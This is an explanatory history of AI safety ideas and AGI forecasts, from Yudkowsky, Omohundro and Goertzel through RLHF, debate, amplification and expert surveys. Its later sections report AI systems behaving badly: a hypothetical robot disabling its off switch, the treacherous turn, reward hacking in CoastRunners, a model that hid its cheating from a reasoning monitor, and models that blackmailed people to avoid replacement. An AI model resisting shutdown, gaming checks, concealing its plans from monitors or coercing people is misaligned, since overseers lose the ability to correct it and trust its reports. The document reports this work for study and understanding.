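Eliezer Yudkowsky's recollections from 2008 suggest that he mainly rejected his old reasons for confidence. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he recalled that in 2001 he had seen Friendly AI as something to do "just to be sure", because he did not know whether a superintelligence could turn everything into paperclips. He changed his mind while writing a science-fiction story about a device that forces a particular outcome. He began to think of intelligence as a process that steers the future towards a target, and saw that the target could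 be anything. He realised that his own 1997 design would have turned everything it could reach into tools with no use, such as computers with no programs to run.

In 2001, Eliezer Yudkowsky expected a well-built AI to correct its programmers' mistakes, so that any competent team would end up with much the same Friendly AI. He gave up this optimism in late 2002, according to *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008). He decided not to go ahead "until I know positively that the ground is safe".

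Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin who often criticised the institute, agreed that the theory had improved. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005), he noted that the institute's earlier guidelines had relied on words such as "good" and "mistaken" without defining them.

Researchers kept the idea of an AI that is unsure of its goals. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley showed mathematically that a robot can have reason to let a person switch it off if it is uncertain what that person wants, because the person's decision is evidence of what they want. The robot loses this reason if it becomes certain, or concludes that the person is too irrational to learn from.

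### Why almost any goal could be dangerous

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro argued that even a chess-playing robot could be dangerous without careful design. Suppose its goal is to win as many games as possible, and it expects to win 1,000 if it keeps running. A 10 percent chance that its owners will switch it off before it starts reduces its expected wins to 900. Disabling the switch would restore the other 100, and its goal gives it no reason not to.

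For the same reason, the robot would seek more computers to help it find better moves, and would make copies of itself to play more games. It would resist an owner who wanted it to play draughts, since it would then win fewer chess games. It would do all this even if it had no hatred of people and no instinct for survival.

By 2011, Omohundro could prove in simple mathematical models that fully rational systems able to rewrite themselves would avoid changing their own goals and would stop others from changing them. Such systems need too much computing power to build, but he argued that many less rational systems, including those that engineers had designed for a purpose, would show the same tendencies.

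The argument is strongest for an AI that plans far ahead and always benefits from more time and resources. A robot that cares only about its current game gains little by preventing a shutdown next week. Bostrom later added that an AI with bad goals might behave well while it was weak so that people wouldn't correct it. He called the later change in its behaviour the "treacherous turn". If he was right, good test results could be misleading.

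### Proof before building

In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), part of his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky wrote that he wanted an AI that could go through "a billion sequential self-modifications" without any change to its values. He wrote that testing could not guarantee this.

Some arithmetic shows why he wanted something like a proof. Suppose each modification has a one-in-a-million chance of damaging the AI's values, independently of the others. The chance that the values survive a billion modifications is

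(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000,000 ≈ e^(−1,000)

which is practically zero. To keep the total risk to about 1 percent, the risk from each modification would have to be about one in 100 billion, and nobody could run enough tests to establish that. The calculation depends on the AI rewriting itself an enormous number of times and never repairing the damage.

The guarantee would cover how the AI chose its actions. He did not expect to prove that those actions would turn out well, because nobody can prove theorems about everything that might happen in the world.

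### The "Scary Idea"

When Goertzel wrote about his OpenCog project on his blog in October 2010, some of the institute's supporters replied that they hoped it would fail, so that he wouldn't kill everybody. One said that going ahead without being completely sure of an AI's safety amounted to "committing the Holocaust".

Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, described the belief behind these comments. The "Scary Idea" was that anyone who built advanced AGI without a provably safe design, or something close to one, would very probably end the human race. Goertzel could not find a clear argument for this in writing, so he put one together from what he had heard and read:

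- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people.
- Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values could soon develop ones that left no room for humans.
- An AGI that reached a certain level would probably improve itself very quickly, and people would have little hope of stopping it.
- Unless its makers had designed it to be provably Friendly, the resulting AI would probably not respect people's right to exist.

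Goertzel found the first claim plausible and doubted the others. He thought human values were robust because they had already changed a lot and taken many forms. He accepted that a very fast takeoff could happen, but only after an AGI had clearly shown the intelligence of a very clever human, and he expected fairly gradual progress up to that point. He was more worried about "nasty humans" misusing early AGI. He said Hanson, Bostrom and Kurzweil did not accept the Scary Idea either.

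He also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe. Any proof about a physical machine assumes certain laws of physics, and physicists sometimes revise them. Nobody knew how to turn an everyday idea like "safety" into a goal precise enough to use in a proof. And he suspected that any AGI efficient enough to build would be somewhat unpredictable. He had sketched a design, GOLEM, that might be provably safe, but it would have needed far too much computing power.

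Instead, he wanted to build artificial toddlers, video-game characters and robot butlers, and to study their ethics as well as their intelligence. Researchers would use the results to develop a theory of AGI. Humanity could then decide whether to build a superhuman AI, pause, or set up an AI Nanny. He also thought people would die because of delay, since AGI could cure diseases. He answered the Holocaust comment by saying that people who avoided building beneficial AGI were "killing my grandma".

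The dispute depended largely on how quickly AI would become superintelligent. If an artificial toddler could do so over a weekend, Goertzel's experiments would be as dangerous as the superintelligence he hoped to learn about. If progress was gradual, researchers who refused to build anything would give up their best source of evidence. Researchers have since studied many generations of AI, each more capable than the last, so Goertzel was right that such experiments were possible. But he said little about why lessons from an artificial toddler should apply to something far more intelligent than its teachers.

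### MIRI's mathematics

After 2013, MIRI worked mainly on problems in mathematics and logic. Its researchers hoped to understand ideal versions of reasoning, planning and self-improvement, so that engineers could one day build an AI whose behaviour they understood. Three of the problems were:

- **Trusting a successor.** An AI that rewrites itself should check that the new version will reason correctly. But a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 implies that a consistent mathematical system of any real power cannot prove that everything it proves is true. An AI that relied on such a system could not prove that a successor using the same system was trustworthy. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff looked for ways round this in 2013.
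- **Accepting shutdown.** In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares and colleagues tried to write goals for an AI that would neither resist its off switch nor try to get someone to press it. None of the proposals they examined met all their requirements.
- **Reasoning about unproved mathematics.** Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows everything that follows from its beliefs. A real computer does not know the trillionth digit of pi until it works it out. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published a method for assigning sensible probabilities to such statements, but it was far too slow for practical use.

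This was real progress in mathematics, but it did not produce a safe AI or a design for one.

In October 2013, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser defended the programme against Karnofsky and two Stanford researchers: Amodei, who was working in biophysics, and Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science. According to MIRI's summary (2014), Steinhardt thought that logic-based methods were unlikely to scale to human-level AI and that statistical methods could be very robust.

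MIRI's full transcript includes an argument about an AI that makes people happy by making them smile, then fills the universe with smiley faces. Steinhardt called such an AI "extraordinarily dysfunctional". He and Amodei thought that a machine too crude to tell happiness from a smile would fail long before it became dangerous. Yudkowsky replied that the AI understood the difference, and that the programmers had misunderstood its goal. An AI can notice that its beliefs are false when its predictions fail, but having the wrong values doesn't cause any failure by its own standards.

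Steinhardt expected companies to look for ways to teach AI goals that nobody could write down, because their products would need them. When Yudkowsky asked who was working on this, Steinhardt did not know of anyone. Yudkowsky said he believed that would "still be true in 30 years", or words very close to it. Less than four years later, Amodei helped publish a well-known method for doing this. Yudkowsky had been asking for more, a process that could work out human values in general and keep working as an AI rewrote itself. But he had underestimated how soon people with commercial reasons would start on the problem.

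### MIRI's verdict on its own work

From 2017, MIRI put much of its effort into a newer project, most of which it kept private. It wanted to find a foundation for AI that would be easier to understand and align than gradient descent, the method by which modern AI systems learn. Gradient descent makes many tiny adjustments to the numbers in a neural network to reduce its errors. Nobody chooses those numbers individually, so nobody fully understands the result.

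Soares, by then the executive director, said in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He was unsure whether the theory was wrong, the problem was too hard or MIRI had carried out the work badly, but he knew it was going too slowly given how soon AGI might arrive.

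He was judging only the project that began in 2017. Garrabrant and others were still working on the older mathematics and published new results the same year. MIRI's leaders were also pessimistic about most of the other proposals they had seen. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced a new overview of 11 of these proposals, by MIRI researcher Evan Hubinger, alongside the bad news.

MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time to prevent human extinction. MIRI's main aim had therefore become an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

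### The turn to experiments

In January 2014, Steinhardt told Muehlhauser how he would explain AI safety to other researchers, according to notes that MIRI (2014) published. He would say that people increasingly relied on autonomous systems and that badly engineered ones could do harm. Muehlhauser had once drafted something similar, titled "Trustworthy autonomous programs", but some people were not excited by it.

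Amodei, Steinhardt and four others took this approach in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). They wrote about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that nobody intended, and used a cleaning robot to illustrate five problems:

- **Side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- **Reward hacking.** Its designers reward it for seeing no mess, so it covers the mess up or closes its eyes.
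- **Scalable oversight.** It should throw away sweet wrappers but not a lost phone, and its owner has no time to check every object.
- **Safe exploration.** It should try out new ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- **Changed conditions.** Habits that it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

Researchers could work on these problems with the systems they had, because none of the problems requires a superintelligence. In the 2013 debate, Amodei and Steinhardt had said that academics needed only a plain English description of a problem and could formalise it themselves. Yudkowsky thought MIRI would have to solve at least half of a problem before handing it over. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which Amodei and Steinhardt co-wrote, tested their view, and many machine-learning researchers took up the problems.

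An example of reward hacking soon appeared at OpenAI. In December 2016, Jack Clark and Amodei described a program that had learned to play a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, and the program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three of them repeatedly. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but it scored about 20 percent more than human players on average.

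The plans changed partly because deep learning had begun to work. In 2001, Yudkowsky could imagine writing an AI's goals into a system he understood. Researchers in 2016 had neural networks that nobody had written line by line, so they had no obvious place to put the goals and little that a proof could refer to. But they could run the networks and see what happened. Legg had long held that safety work needed a concrete design to study, and researchers now had many such designs.

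New people also brought different skills. Amodei and Steinhardt knew machine learning, and OpenAI and DeepMind could give such researchers salaries and computers. Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who had developed some of MIRI's mathematics in 2012 and 2013, later led much of the new work at OpenAI. He still worked on the problem of superintelligence, but he looked for solutions that could start from the AI people were already building.

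### Learning from human preferences

Hibbard had proposed an early version of the next idea in 2001. He wanted simple machines to learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and bodies, and then use what they had learned to reward more intelligent machines. Yudkowsky's smiley-face example describes how such a plan might go wrong.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Legg, Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind made a method of this kind work. A program tries out actions in a simulation, and a person watches two clips of its behaviour, each a second or two long, and chooses the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. The first program then trains to get high scores from the reward model, while the person keeps comparing new clips.

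The reward model gives each clip a total score, R. It estimates the chance that the person will prefer clip A to clip B as

P(A over B) = e^(R_A) / (e^(R_A) + e^(R_B))

If the reward model scores clip A at 2 and clip B at 1, for example, it predicts about a 73 percent chance that the person will choose A. If the person chooses B, training adjusts the model to score clips like B higher and clips like A lower.

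A person taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. Writing a formula for a good backflip would have been hard, but recognising one was easy. Across the experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1 percent of what the programs did. Atari games took about 5,500 comparisons each, and the results were uneven.

One simulated robot also showed the weakness of the method. The researchers wanted it to grasp an object. Instead, it learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, because the person judging the clips mistook this for grasping and rewarded it. In 2013, Yudkowsky had warned that an AI that learned what people approve of would also learn all the ways to fool them.

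### Debate and amplification

Christiano and his colleagues knew that people could not judge everything by watching it. Someone can recognise a backflip, but may not be able to tell whether a new drug is safe or a million lines of code contain a hidden flaw. In 2018, the researchers published two ways to help people make such judgements.

In *AI Safety via Debate*, Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed that two AI systems argue for different answers while a person judged which had been more truthful and useful. For example, if one system recommends a holiday in Bali, the other might point out that the person's passport won't arrive in time, and the first might reply that there is an express passport service. Each system has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, so the judge only has to follow the points in dispute. The method depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute.

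The researchers tested a very simple version with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only a few pixels of each picture. One debater argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels. With six pixels, the judge was right 88.9 percent of the time, compared with 59.4 percent when the pixels were chosen at random. This showed that the game could work, but a picture of a digit offers few opportunities for a persuasive lie.

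The other method was amplification, which Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Amodei tested in *Supervising Strong Learners by Amplifying Weak Experts*. It works in rounds:

1. A person takes a question that is too hard to answer alone and splits it into easier ones.
2. Copies of an AI answer the easier questions, and the person combines their answers.
3. The AI trains on these results until it can answer the hard question directly.
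4. The person repeats the process with the improved AI and a harder question.

Someone who had to assess a plan for a city's railways could ask one copy of the AI about cost, another about safety and a third about passenger numbers. The researchers hoped the AI would become more capable in each round while still answering as the person would have with enough time and help. They tested the method on five simple computing problems, such as finding the shortest route through a network, with a program in place of the person.

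Amplification assumes that people can split hard questions into easier ones. Some hard questions may depend on an insight that appears in none of the parts, and small mistakes could build up from one round to the next. Omohundro had pointed out in 2011 that people would probably need the help of advanced AI to make advanced AI safe, and debate and amplification were both attempts to solve that problem.

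### What failure would look like

In March 2019, Christiano's post *What Failure Looks Like* described two disasters that might happen if these methods were not good enough. Both would unfold more slowly than a sudden takeover of the world by a single AI.

In one scenario, which Christiano called "going out with a whimper", people get better and better at achieving whatever they can measure. It is easier to train an AI to reduce the number of reported crimes than to prevent crime, and easier to train one to persuade someone than to help them find the truth. At first, people notice the difference and correct it. As AI systems run more of the economy and government, fewer people understand what is happening, and official figures look good while real conditions get worse.

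In Christiano's other scenario, training accidentally produces systems that seek influence. Such a system has reason to behave well during training, because good behaviour gets it deployed. This is close to Bostrom's treacherous turn, but Christiano imagined many such systems spread throughout society. They might cooperate with people until a war or other crisis caused several to fail at once, and people could then be unable to regain control.

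His first scenario does not require the AI to have a secret plan, so evidence against deceptive AI would not rule it out. Unlike Yudkowsky's fast takeoff, it could begin with mediocre systems that companies found useful.

### Where these plans stand in 2026

Training on human feedback became standard. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used it to make language models follow instructions. People preferred their small model's answers to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI used much the same method for ChatGPT later that year, and other companies followed. Many now also use AI systems to provide some of the feedback, which is somewhat similar to amplification.

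Debate is still mostly a research topic. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about stories that the judges had not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent when they had no help. But the researchers already knew the right answers, and debate matters most when nobody knows the answer.

Laboratories still find the kinds of behaviour these methods were meant to prevent. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that cheated on programming tasks, for example by making a program pass its tests without doing the work. The model often wrote down its plan to cheat in its reasoning, where a second model could catch it. When the researchers penalised it for writing such plans, it learned to leave them out and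 went on cheating. Written reasoning does much the same job as Yudkowsky's flight recorder, and it has the weakness he noticed in 2001, which is that it reveals an intention only if the intention is recorded.

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic gave models from several companies access to email at invented firms. Without being told to, some of the models blackmailed an executive or leaked confidential documents when this seemed the only way to avoid being replaced or to achieve their goals. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailed much more often when it wrote that the situation was real than when it wrote that it was in a test. Results like these are good evidence about everyday use only if a model behaves the same way when it thinks nobody is testing it.

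## What did surveys and interviews of other researchers show?

The people who debated these safety plans mostly assumed that somebody would eventually build AGI, but many other AI researchers did not. In 2006, Dartmouth College hosted AI@50, a conference marking fifty years since the workshop that launched the field. The organisers asked the audience how soon machines would be able to simulate learning "and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of the 123 people who voted, 41 percent chose "more than 50 years" and 41 percent chose "never". Müller and Bostrom (2016) obtained the results from the organisers and published a selection in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*.

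The question set a high bar, since a machine that could do every job but had no sense of humour might not meet it. Polls over the next ten years produced much earlier dates, but most of them set a lower bar, and several mainly surveyed people who already took AGI seriously.

### Polls at two conferences

In March 2009, Goertzel and two colleagues questioned 21 people at AGI-09, the second annual conference on AGI. Eleven were academics, including six doctoral students, and all but four were doing AI research (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel 2010, *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*). The response rate is unknown, and the answers were not anonymous.

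The main survey question was when an AI would pass the Turing test by conversing well enough to be taken for a human. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, reports in its summary, *AGI-09 Survey*, that the median answers were 2020 for a 10 percent chance, 2040 for 50 percent and 2075 for 90 percent. The median respondent expected Nobel-quality science in 2045, only five years after the Turing test. One respondent thought the science would be easier, because an AI taking the test would have to hide how clever it was.

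Most respondents to the survey in *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) doubted that even $100 billion a year in funding would speed up progress much. They were especially sceptical of putting the money into a few approaches, and several wanted modest sums for many different teams, much as Legg proposed the same year.

Goertzel and his colleagues also asked how likely a bad outcome for humanity would be if the first AGI to pass the test came from an open-source project, the US military or a for-profit company. Only four people gave the same probability for all three. Most thought the builder mattered but disagreed about which would be worst. Four put the chance of a bad outcome above 60 percent whoever built it. Some feared the AGI itself, and others feared the people who would control it. The founders of DeepMind and OpenAI later disagreed over the same question.

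The respondents also had high hopes. One imagined "a long and pleasant retirement for everyone", and Goertzel and colleagues thought hopes like this motivated much of the research. Goertzel and colleagues also concluded that the belief that human-level AGI was "just around the corner" was no longer fringe. But a poll of people at an AGI conference cannot show that, because anyone who thought the idea absurd probably wouldn't have attended.

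*Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) polled a more mixed audience at an Oxford conference on machine intelligence in January 2011. Thirty-five people responded, about 41 percent of those asked, and only eight of them were in AI or robotics. The survey's definition of a human-level machine was stricter than the Turing test, requiring the ability to replace people in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. The median dates were 2028 for a 10 percent chance of such a machine, 2050 for a 50 percent chance and 2150 for a 90 percent chance.

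Respondents to Sandberg and Bostrom's poll gave most of the probability to extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, with less in between. Many individuals thought both extremes were likely, so the pattern was not just a split between optimists and pessimists. People who gave an open-source project a better chance of building the first AGI also tended to expect an extremely good outcome. They may have thought open source was safer, or just been optimistic about both. Sandberg and Bostrom called the poll informal and warned that its respondents were self-selected.

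### The AGI community and the most-cited researchers

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom put the same questions to four groups, which makes their survey the best evidence of how the AGI community differed from other researchers. By "high-level machine intelligence" they meant a machine that could do most people's jobs no worse than an average person would. They avoided the term AGI for fear of alienating anyone.

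The dates and the chance of superintelligence in this table are medians, and the outcomes are averages:

| Group | Replies | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance | Superintelligence within 30 years | Extremely good outcome | Extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI conferences, 2012 | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 90% | 28% | 24% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 50% | 20% | 8% |
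| Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 55% | 31% | 6% |
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 60% | 17% | 18% |

The AGI community expected human-level machines only about ten years before the most-cited authors did. They disagreed much more about what would happen next. The AGI group was almost sure that superintelligence would follow within thirty years, while the most-cited authors gave it even odds. Among the AGI group, 46 percent also thought that emulating a whole brain might be one of the most useful approaches to building human-level machines, compared with none of the most-cited authors.

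The AGI community gave more weight than the most-cited authors to both an extremely good outcome and an existential catastrophe. The difference was larger for catastrophe, which it thought three times as likely as they did. Counting the milder outcomes too, it gave 53 percent to good results and 36 percent to bad ones, compared with 60 and 21 percent among the most-cited authors. The Greek researchers were the most hopeful of all about an extremely good result, so only its fear set the AGI community apart. That fear makes sense given its other beliefs, because people who expect machines far beyond human ability have less reason to expect an ordinary future.

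The timing of the survey may have exaggerated the difference. Müller and Bostrom had organised a conference on the risks of AGI alongside the AGI conference, and they sent out their questions about ten days later. Their email said the results would go into Bostrom's book on superintelligence. People who had just attended were far more likely to reply than Greek researchers who had probably never heard of Müller or Bostrom.

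Participants at the AGI conferences gave 72 of the survey's 170 replies, which affects its best-known results, a median date of 2040 for a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence and a 31 percent chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. The other three groups each gave a median date of 2048 or later for the 50 percent chance.

Some of the strongest sceptics did not take part in the survey. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-time critic of AI who had been a keynote speaker at the philosophy conference, told Müller and Bostrom, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." He added that any discussion of imminent superintelligence was misguided. They then pressed 28 other people who had not replied, and three responded. Those three did not give especially late dates for human-level machine intelligence, but the other 25 still did not reply. The averages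 also exclude the 16.5 percent of participants who answered "never" when asked for the year by which it would be 90 percent likely.

### Kruel's interviews

From 2011 to 2013, Alexander Kruel, who posted on LessWrong as XiXiDu, emailed researchers a list of questions and published their replies. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) reproduces the email, in which Kruel said he was not a journalist and wanted to learn how academics saw AGI and its risks. He wrote to highly cited people, people he found through keyword searches, and people LessWrong readers suggested. Legg and Schmidhuber both answered.

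AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* covers interviews with 37 experts. Among those who gave full numerical answers, the median dates for a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of human-level AI were 2025, 2035 and 2070. The 50 percent date was earlier than in any of the four groups. Yet most of the experts seem to have found it implausible that such an AI would wipe out humanity.

The early dates are partly the result of leaving out people who would not give numbers, because their answers could not be included in a median of three dates. John Tromp, who worked on the mathematics of board games, thought computers would master only well-defined, specialised tasks in his lifetime, and refused to look further ahead. Peter Gacs, a computer scientist, said it would take at least eighty more years for jokes about stupid machines to go out of date.

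Michael Littman, a professor at Rutgers who worked on reinforcement learning, put the chance of human-level AI at 10 percent by 2050, 50 percent by 2062 and 90 percent by 2112. When a reader questioned how quickly the odds rose, he explained that he had got 2050, mostly for fun, by extending a graph of progress on a different problem in computer science. He had once run a similar survey, and thought it "says more about the mental state of researchers" than about the future.

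Littman did not believe an AI could become superintelligent just by thinking. He argued that intelligence involves trying things in the world and seeing what works, which takes time however fast the machine is. He gave a human-level AI a 1 percent chance of becoming superhuman within five years. He also thought nobody could prove an AI friendly, since people had not managed to prove this about one another in thousands of years. Whenever he demonstrated a learning robot, somebody asked if it was the first step towards Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. He thought the public was worried enough already and needed to understand the technology better.

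Abram Demski, a doctoral student at the University of Southern California, expected human-level AI much sooner, with a 50 percent chance by 2027. He said he had doubled and halved his estimates in the few minutes he spent on them. He gave a self-improving AI a 90 percent chance of becoming massively superhuman within five years if it could get more computing power, and almost no chance if it could not.

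Demski also worked out a probability that a badly made AI would cause human extinction. He listed five conditions and multiplied them:

- The AI has long-term goals of its own: 10 percent.
- Nobody has socialised it: 10 percent.
- It finds spare computing power on the internet: 90 percent.
- Its goal implies human extinction: 50 percent.
- It has no equally capable rivals: 10 percent.

The result is 0.00045, or about 1 in 2,200, which he rounded up to 1 in 1,000 to allow for other ways it might happen. He saw that this approach was weak because each reason a disaster might not happen makes the total smaller, so someone who looks for such reasons will always get a low number.

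Like Littman, Demski did not think people could solve safety before they knew how to build an AGI, because a safe design also has to work. But he wanted moderately more money for safety research, and he had taken the argument for caution seriously. He recalled that Yudkowsky had asked him on the phone a few years earlier whether he would publish the correct logic for AI if he found it. Demski said yes, and Yudkowsky would not work with him.

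Other interviews show that expecting AGI early did not require a particular view of what would follow. Monica Anderson, an AI entrepreneur, gave AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2026 but said machines would never be significantly better than people at predicting everyday life, because the world is too complicated. Kevin Korb of Monash University gave it the same chance by 2200, yet he thought a singularity would follow if AGI came from a breakthrough in design. Yudkowsky's circle usually presented early AGI, rapid self-improvement and great danger as one scenario, but many of Kruel's respondents accepted one part and rejected another.

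### A larger survey, and the effect of wording

In 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues ran the first large survey of mainstream researchers, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They wrote to 1,634 people who had published at the two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and 352 (21 percent) replied. They left the subject out of the invitation to avoid attracting only people with strong views. They also compared people who had replied with a sample of those who had not, and found little difference in seniority, citations, gender or country. These steps make the survey much more trustworthy than the earlier ones, although the people who replied could still have been more interested in AGI than those who did not.

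The researchers used a stricter standard for machine intelligence than Müller and Bostrom had, requiring machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The respondents' combined answers gave a 10 percent chance of this within nine years and a 50 percent chance within 45 years, or by 2061. The median respondent put the chance of an extremely good outcome at 20 percent and of an extremely bad one, such as human extinction, at 5 percent. Nearly half wanted society to give more priority to research on AI's risks, and 12 percent wanted less.

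They also gave a 50 percent chance that machines vastly better than people at all professions would follow within thirty years. The most-cited authors had given the same answer to a similar question, while the AGI community had said 90 percent. This is fairly strong evidence that the AGI community really differed from other researchers about takeoff. The difference over dates looks small beside the one Grace and colleagues found between researchers with first degrees from Asia, who expected such machines in 30 years, and those with first degrees from North America, who expected them in 74.

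Wording also made a large difference. Grace and colleagues randomly divided people into two groups. They asked one group how many years it would take for the chance of such machines to reach 50 percent, and the median answer was 40 years. They asked the other group how likely such machines were within 40 years. The median answer was 30 percent, but it should have been about 50 percent if the wording made no difference. The researchers had meant to ask the second group about 50 years, and a typing error made this comparison possible, according to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016).

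Asking about jobs instead of tasks changed the answers even more. Some people first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons and a few other workers, and then when machines could replace everyone. Their median date for a 50 percent chance of replacing everyone was 90 years away, compared with 40 for people asked about tasks. The gap is hard to explain, because a machine that can do every task can also do every job. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded people how much is involved in them, or people asked about "every task" may have pictured something easier than was intended.

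Grace and colleagues used two kinds of question, one asking for the year in which the chance would reach a given level and the other for the chance by a given year. They did not know which wording gave better forecasts, so they averaged the answers. The surveys of 2009 to 2013 had used only the first wording, which produces earlier dates.

### How expert views have moved

Expert opinion hardly changed for some years after 2016. *Forecasting AI Progress*, a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, found no significant change in the overall forecast. But among people who had also answered in 2016, the combined date for a 50 percent chance moved from 2062 to 2076. The next survey by Grace's group, in 2022, gave a date of 2060.

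Researchers' forecasts then shortened quickly. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT came out. The forecast date for human-level machine intelligence was now 2047, and the date for machines that could do every job had fallen from 2164 to 2116. AI Impacts reports a response rate of only 15 percent, but the 2022 rate was similar, so this probably does not explain the change. The answers still depended on how the question was worded. Researchers who named a year for a 50 percent chance put human-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while answers about the chance by a given year implied 34 years.

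Researchers also became less hopeful between 2016 and 2023. Their median estimate of the chance of an extremely good outcome fell from 20 to 10 percent, while their median estimate for an extremely bad one stayed at 5 percent. The share who wanted safety research to have higher priority rose from 49 to 70 percent, which brought mainstream researchers closer on this point to those who had worried about AGI since the early 2000s.

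The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the latest survey, conducted in April and May 2026. The panel included AI scientists, economists, people from industry and policy, and superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. The survey defined AGI as a system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

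These dates look no earlier than the one from 2023, but they come from different people answering a different question. They also apply only if AGI arrives this century. Multiplying the experts' two median answers gives a roughly 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050. In 2025, the institute had also asked the panel's question about AI's effect on society. Over nine months, the share of experts who thought AI would most likely be the technology of the century by 2040, about as important as electricity was, rose from 38 to 53 percent.

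The panel may still have been too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that experts and superforecasters in an earlier study underestimated AI's progress on three standard tests. In the 2026 survey, the institute also asked about a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, of how long a software task, in hours of skilled human work, a model can complete 80 percent of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

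## When did they expect AGI, and how well have the dates held up?

Surveys combine the guesses of people who are rarely held accountable for them, but several early researchers gave a year under their own names. Some were predicting when AGI would arrive, while others were saying when they hoped to have built it.

| Who and when | Date given | Milestone | Kind of statement | Position in December 2026 |
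|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, September 1999 | 2020 | Other researchers solve AI without him | Forecast | Passed |
| Yudkowsky, January 2000 | 2010, preferably 2005 | A seed AI becomes smarter than humans | Target | Missed |
| Yudkowsky, 2001 | 2005 to 2020 | The singularity | Forecast | Passed |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 2029 | A computer passes the Turing test | Forecast | Open, or already met on an easy version |
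| Kurzweil, 2005 | 2045 | The singularity | Forecast | Open |
| Goertzel, 2006 | About 2016 | A good singularity | Forecast that depended on a huge effort | Passed |
| Legg, 2009 | Most likely 2025, on average 2028 | Roughly human-level AGI | Forecast | Open |
| Legg, December 2011 | By the end of 2019 | A simple "proto-AGI" | Forecast | About two years late |
| Hassabis, before 2020 | No year known | AGI | None | None to judge |
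| OpenAI's founders, 2015 to 2018 | No year given | AGI | Declined to forecast | None to judge |

### Targets and forecasts

Yudkowsky's date of 2010 was a target. He wrote in his plan that it was "not the most likely date" for success, but the probable deadline for beating more destructive technologies. Missing a target is little evidence of bad forecasting by itself, but Yudkowsky based the deadline on a forecast about nanotechnology. In a 1999 essay, quoted in Ben Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), he guessed that nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010", but the weapons he feared still do not exist.

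In September 1999, Yudkowsky told the Extropians that other researchers would need until 2020 to build AI if he was not running things, and that he would like to finish by 2005. In 2001, the Singularity Institute's best guess was that its AI would become smarter than humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". It added that this was only a guess and depended heavily on funding.

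Early that year, a baby boomer on the mailing list joked that the date of the singularity had moved from 2035 to 2025 and then to 2008, before the mortgage was paid off. In what appears to be his reply, Yudkowsky advised against relying on the singularity to cancel the mortgage, since the range of dates still extended to 2020, though he now thought 2025 was ridiculously late.

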